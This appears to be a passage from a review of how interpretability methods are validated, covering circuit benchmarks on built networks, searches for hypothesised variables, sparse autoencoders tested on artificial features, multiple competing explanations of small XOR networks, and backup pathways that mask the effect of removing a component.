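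These results are mixed evidence on whether methods that score well on a built network also do well on a trained one. Across all ten methods, the rank correlation between the score on the known circuit and closeness to the model's behaviour is about 0 for GPT-2 and 0.65 for Qwen-2.5. Much of this gap comes from one method, exact replacement. Without it, the correlations are 0.35 and 0.58. With so few methods, these figures are all imprecise.

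Behavioural scores may also favour methods that resemble the test. On GPT-2, the gradient estimate did much better with values from another input than with average values. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test also substitutes values from another input. On the known circuit, the advantage disappeared (0.73 against 0.78).

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report eight later entries to the benchmark, all new methods for finding circuits. Several matched or beat the best earlier behavioural scores. The published results include no scores on the known circuit for any of the eight, so it is unclear whether they are better at finding the true circuit or only at reproducing behaviour.

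### Looking for a variable that may not exist

The second part of the benchmark has no known answers. Researchers propose an algorithm that a model might use, then search for directions that behave like one of the algorithm's variables. For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 might carry a 1 from the units to the tens. If the researchers replace that variable with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the share of these replacements that have the predicted effect.

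Gemma-2 scored at chance on this test. The best method averaged 54 per cent on Llama-3.1, which Mueller and colleagues consider only a weak sign of success. They acknowledge that the models may not have a carry variable. A low score could mean that the method missed the variable or that the model has none, and we could tell which only if we already knew the model's mechanism.

High scores can also be misleading. In pairs of sums that differed mainly in whether there was something to carry, directions in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 seemed to hold the carry variable. But in those pairs, the tens digit of the answer always changed along with the carry. The method failed completely on randomly chosen sums, so it had probably found the tens digit instead.

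More flexible methods increase this risk. Arad and colleagues report that adding a non-linear step to the search raised the average score for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58 to 70 per cent. They warn that highly flexible searches can find almost any variable, including ones the model does not contain. A much simpler version also scored 70 per cent, so this gain does not depend on the most flexible search. Both methods still need a test on a network known to lack the variable.

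### Sparse autoencoders and artificial features

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether sparse autoencoders provide better directions for such variables than single neurons do. For each variable, they selected the most useful directions from a published autoencoder and the model's most useful neurons. The autoencoder's average score was lower in all 16 comparisons. For example, neurons averaged 84 per cent for Gemma-2's answer letter on multiple-choice questions, and autoencoder directions averaged 73. The neurons contained the information, but nobody knows what the correct directions were.

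The networks in InterpBench can't fill this gap, because each performs only one task and has too few features to challenge an autoencoder. Researchers have instead tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from known directions. Korznikov and colleagues found that three types of autoencoder reproduced most of the variation in such activations but missed most of the directions.

A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 perpendicular directions all have the same strength when active. Ten are active in 10 per cent of texts and the other 90 in 0.1 per cent. The common directions contribute 10 × 0.1 = 1 to the average squared activation and the rare ones contribute 90 × 0.001 = 0.09. An autoencoder that learned only the ten common directions would reproduce 1/1.09, or about 92 per cent, of the total but miss 90 of the 100 features.

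If two directions are always active together and equally strongly, a single direction halfway between them reproduces both and is sparser, because only one direction is active instead of two. Its cosine similarity with each true direction is only 0.71, so a test that requires a close match would count both as missed.

Researchers can also use artificial features to find faults in measures of quality, as Chanin did, because they can build a perfect autoencoder for comparison only when they know the features' directions.

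Artificial activations follow the theory behind sparse autoencoders, in which every activation is a sum of a few directions. Real networks may not work this way. Gupta and colleagues note that some features of language models appear to be circular and don't fit the theory. A good score on artificial data would therefore prove little about a language model. If the artificial features resemble real ones in how often they occur and overlap, a bad score is more informative, because the autoencoder has failed on data that suit it.

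### Are built networks a fair test?

Lindner and colleagues have a similar worry about compiled networks. These networks are simpler than trained ones, and their variables line up with separate dimensions, so a method could succeed by relying on these properties. The team therefore describes tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique".

Making a compiled network more natural can change its mechanism. Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compressed their networks into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions, and its compressed versions discarded information about irrelevant letters. A network that sorts numbers also kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layers no longer closely matched those of the original (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8). The original had a separate dimension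 for each possible position in the sorted list, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number. The program no longer described the network exactly, even though the training had penalised differences at every layer.

InterpBench deals with this problem by testing the mechanism directly during training. The weights of its networks are distributed much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than Tracr's are. InterpBench also ran ACDC on 11 tasks and measured how accuracy changed as more of the components that ACDC had rejected were removed. The results for its networks correlated more closely with those for ordinary networks than Tracr's did. This supports the claim that InterpBench networks are more realistic than compiled ones, but the ordinary networks were also trained on simple algorithmic tasks, so the comparison is weak evidence about large language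 models.

Gupta and colleagues regard their benchmark as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on it will also fail on a large language model. That is probably true of many failures, but a method can also fail on a built network because of a peculiarity that ordinary training would not produce, such as the very small gradients. A failure is therefore good evidence against a method only if researchers can rule out such peculiarities.

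### Many explanations for one small network

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a trained network, and there may be no single correct explanation to find. An explanation is identifiable if the available observations and interventions rule out every alternative.

A small network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR) shows how two explanations can compete. It should output 1 if exactly one of its inputs, x and y, is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has two neurons, P = x + y and Q = max(0, x + y − 0.5), and its output is 3P − 4Q.

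| x | y | P | Q | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 (OR is true) and that the inputs are not both 1 (AND is false). If any value of P above 0 counts as "on", but only Q's highest value does, then P computes OR and Q computes AND. An observer could also swap these criteria, so that P computes AND and Q computes OR, and this reading would fit every row equally well.

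Interventions can distinguish the two readings. On the input 0, 1, replacing P's value with its value from the input 0, 0 changes the output to 0 − 2 = −2, which counts as 0. This is the expected result if P computes OR, because the replacement turns OR off. If P computes AND, which is already off for 0, 1, the output should have stayed at 1. The OR reading also predicts the correct output for every other replacement of this kind.

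Joshi and colleagues describe this as an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the tests used so far cannot tell apart. They compare it to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised and a magnet would reveal which. The two readings of P and Q belong to the same class if we only observe the network, but we can tell them apart by replacing values.

In larger networks, many explanations can pass even this test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then checked every possible circuit inside it and found 85 that gave the right answer for every input. Each had an average of 536 interpretations in terms of logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. They also tested two algorithms for XOR by replacing values. Both passed perfectly, and between them they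 fitted the network in 159 different ways.

The first total probably overstates the number of distinct explanations, because adding a neuron that makes no difference to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit, which is counted separately. The 159 are more worrying, because the team counted only minimal fits and each one passed the stricter test. Choosing the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

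As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one such fit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

A language model is far larger than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so it's hard to predict whether its size or its number of tasks would have the stronger effect. Nobody can check every circuit in a model of that size. Méloux and colleagues examined the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers. Each can be combined with all the earlier layers to form a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least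 that many.

This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, because several explanations can work equally well for that. It matters for localisation, since "P computes OR" and "P computes AND" can't both be right. In a built network, a method might also find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour but differs from the intended one, and the AUROC would count the difference as an error. The second penalty in InterpBench makes this less likely because it applies when components outside the circuit affect the output.

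### Backup pathways

Some networks have more than one working mechanism for the same task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes cases where researchers remove a component and the behaviour does not change, because another pathway compensates. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect in 2023.

For example, suppose a main component M has a value of 1 on contracts, and a backup component B is active on contracts only if M is not. The output is M + B. The table shows what happens when the network reads a contract.

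| Component removed | M | B | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing M or B alone has no effect, so an investigator who tests one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Measuring activation gives better evidence about M, which is active on contracts, but misses B, which is never active in normal use. A search for sufficient circuits would find two, one with only M and one with only B, but this search alone would not show that the intact network normally uses the one with M.

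An investigator could hold B at its normal value of 0 while removing M. The output then falls to 0, which reveals M's usual contribution. This works only if the investigator already suspects B. Searching for unknown backups by removing components in pairs soon takes a lot of computation, since the 9,216 neurons in the standard version of BERT form about 42 million pairs. Pairs may also not be enough, because there may be more than one backup.

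Backups may therefore be one reason why removing the units a localiser selects sometimes does no more harm than removing random units, as happened with theory of mind. Similarly, the lack of lasting speech trouble after a stroke confined to Broca's region does not prove that the region contributed nothing beforehand, because other tissue may have taken over.
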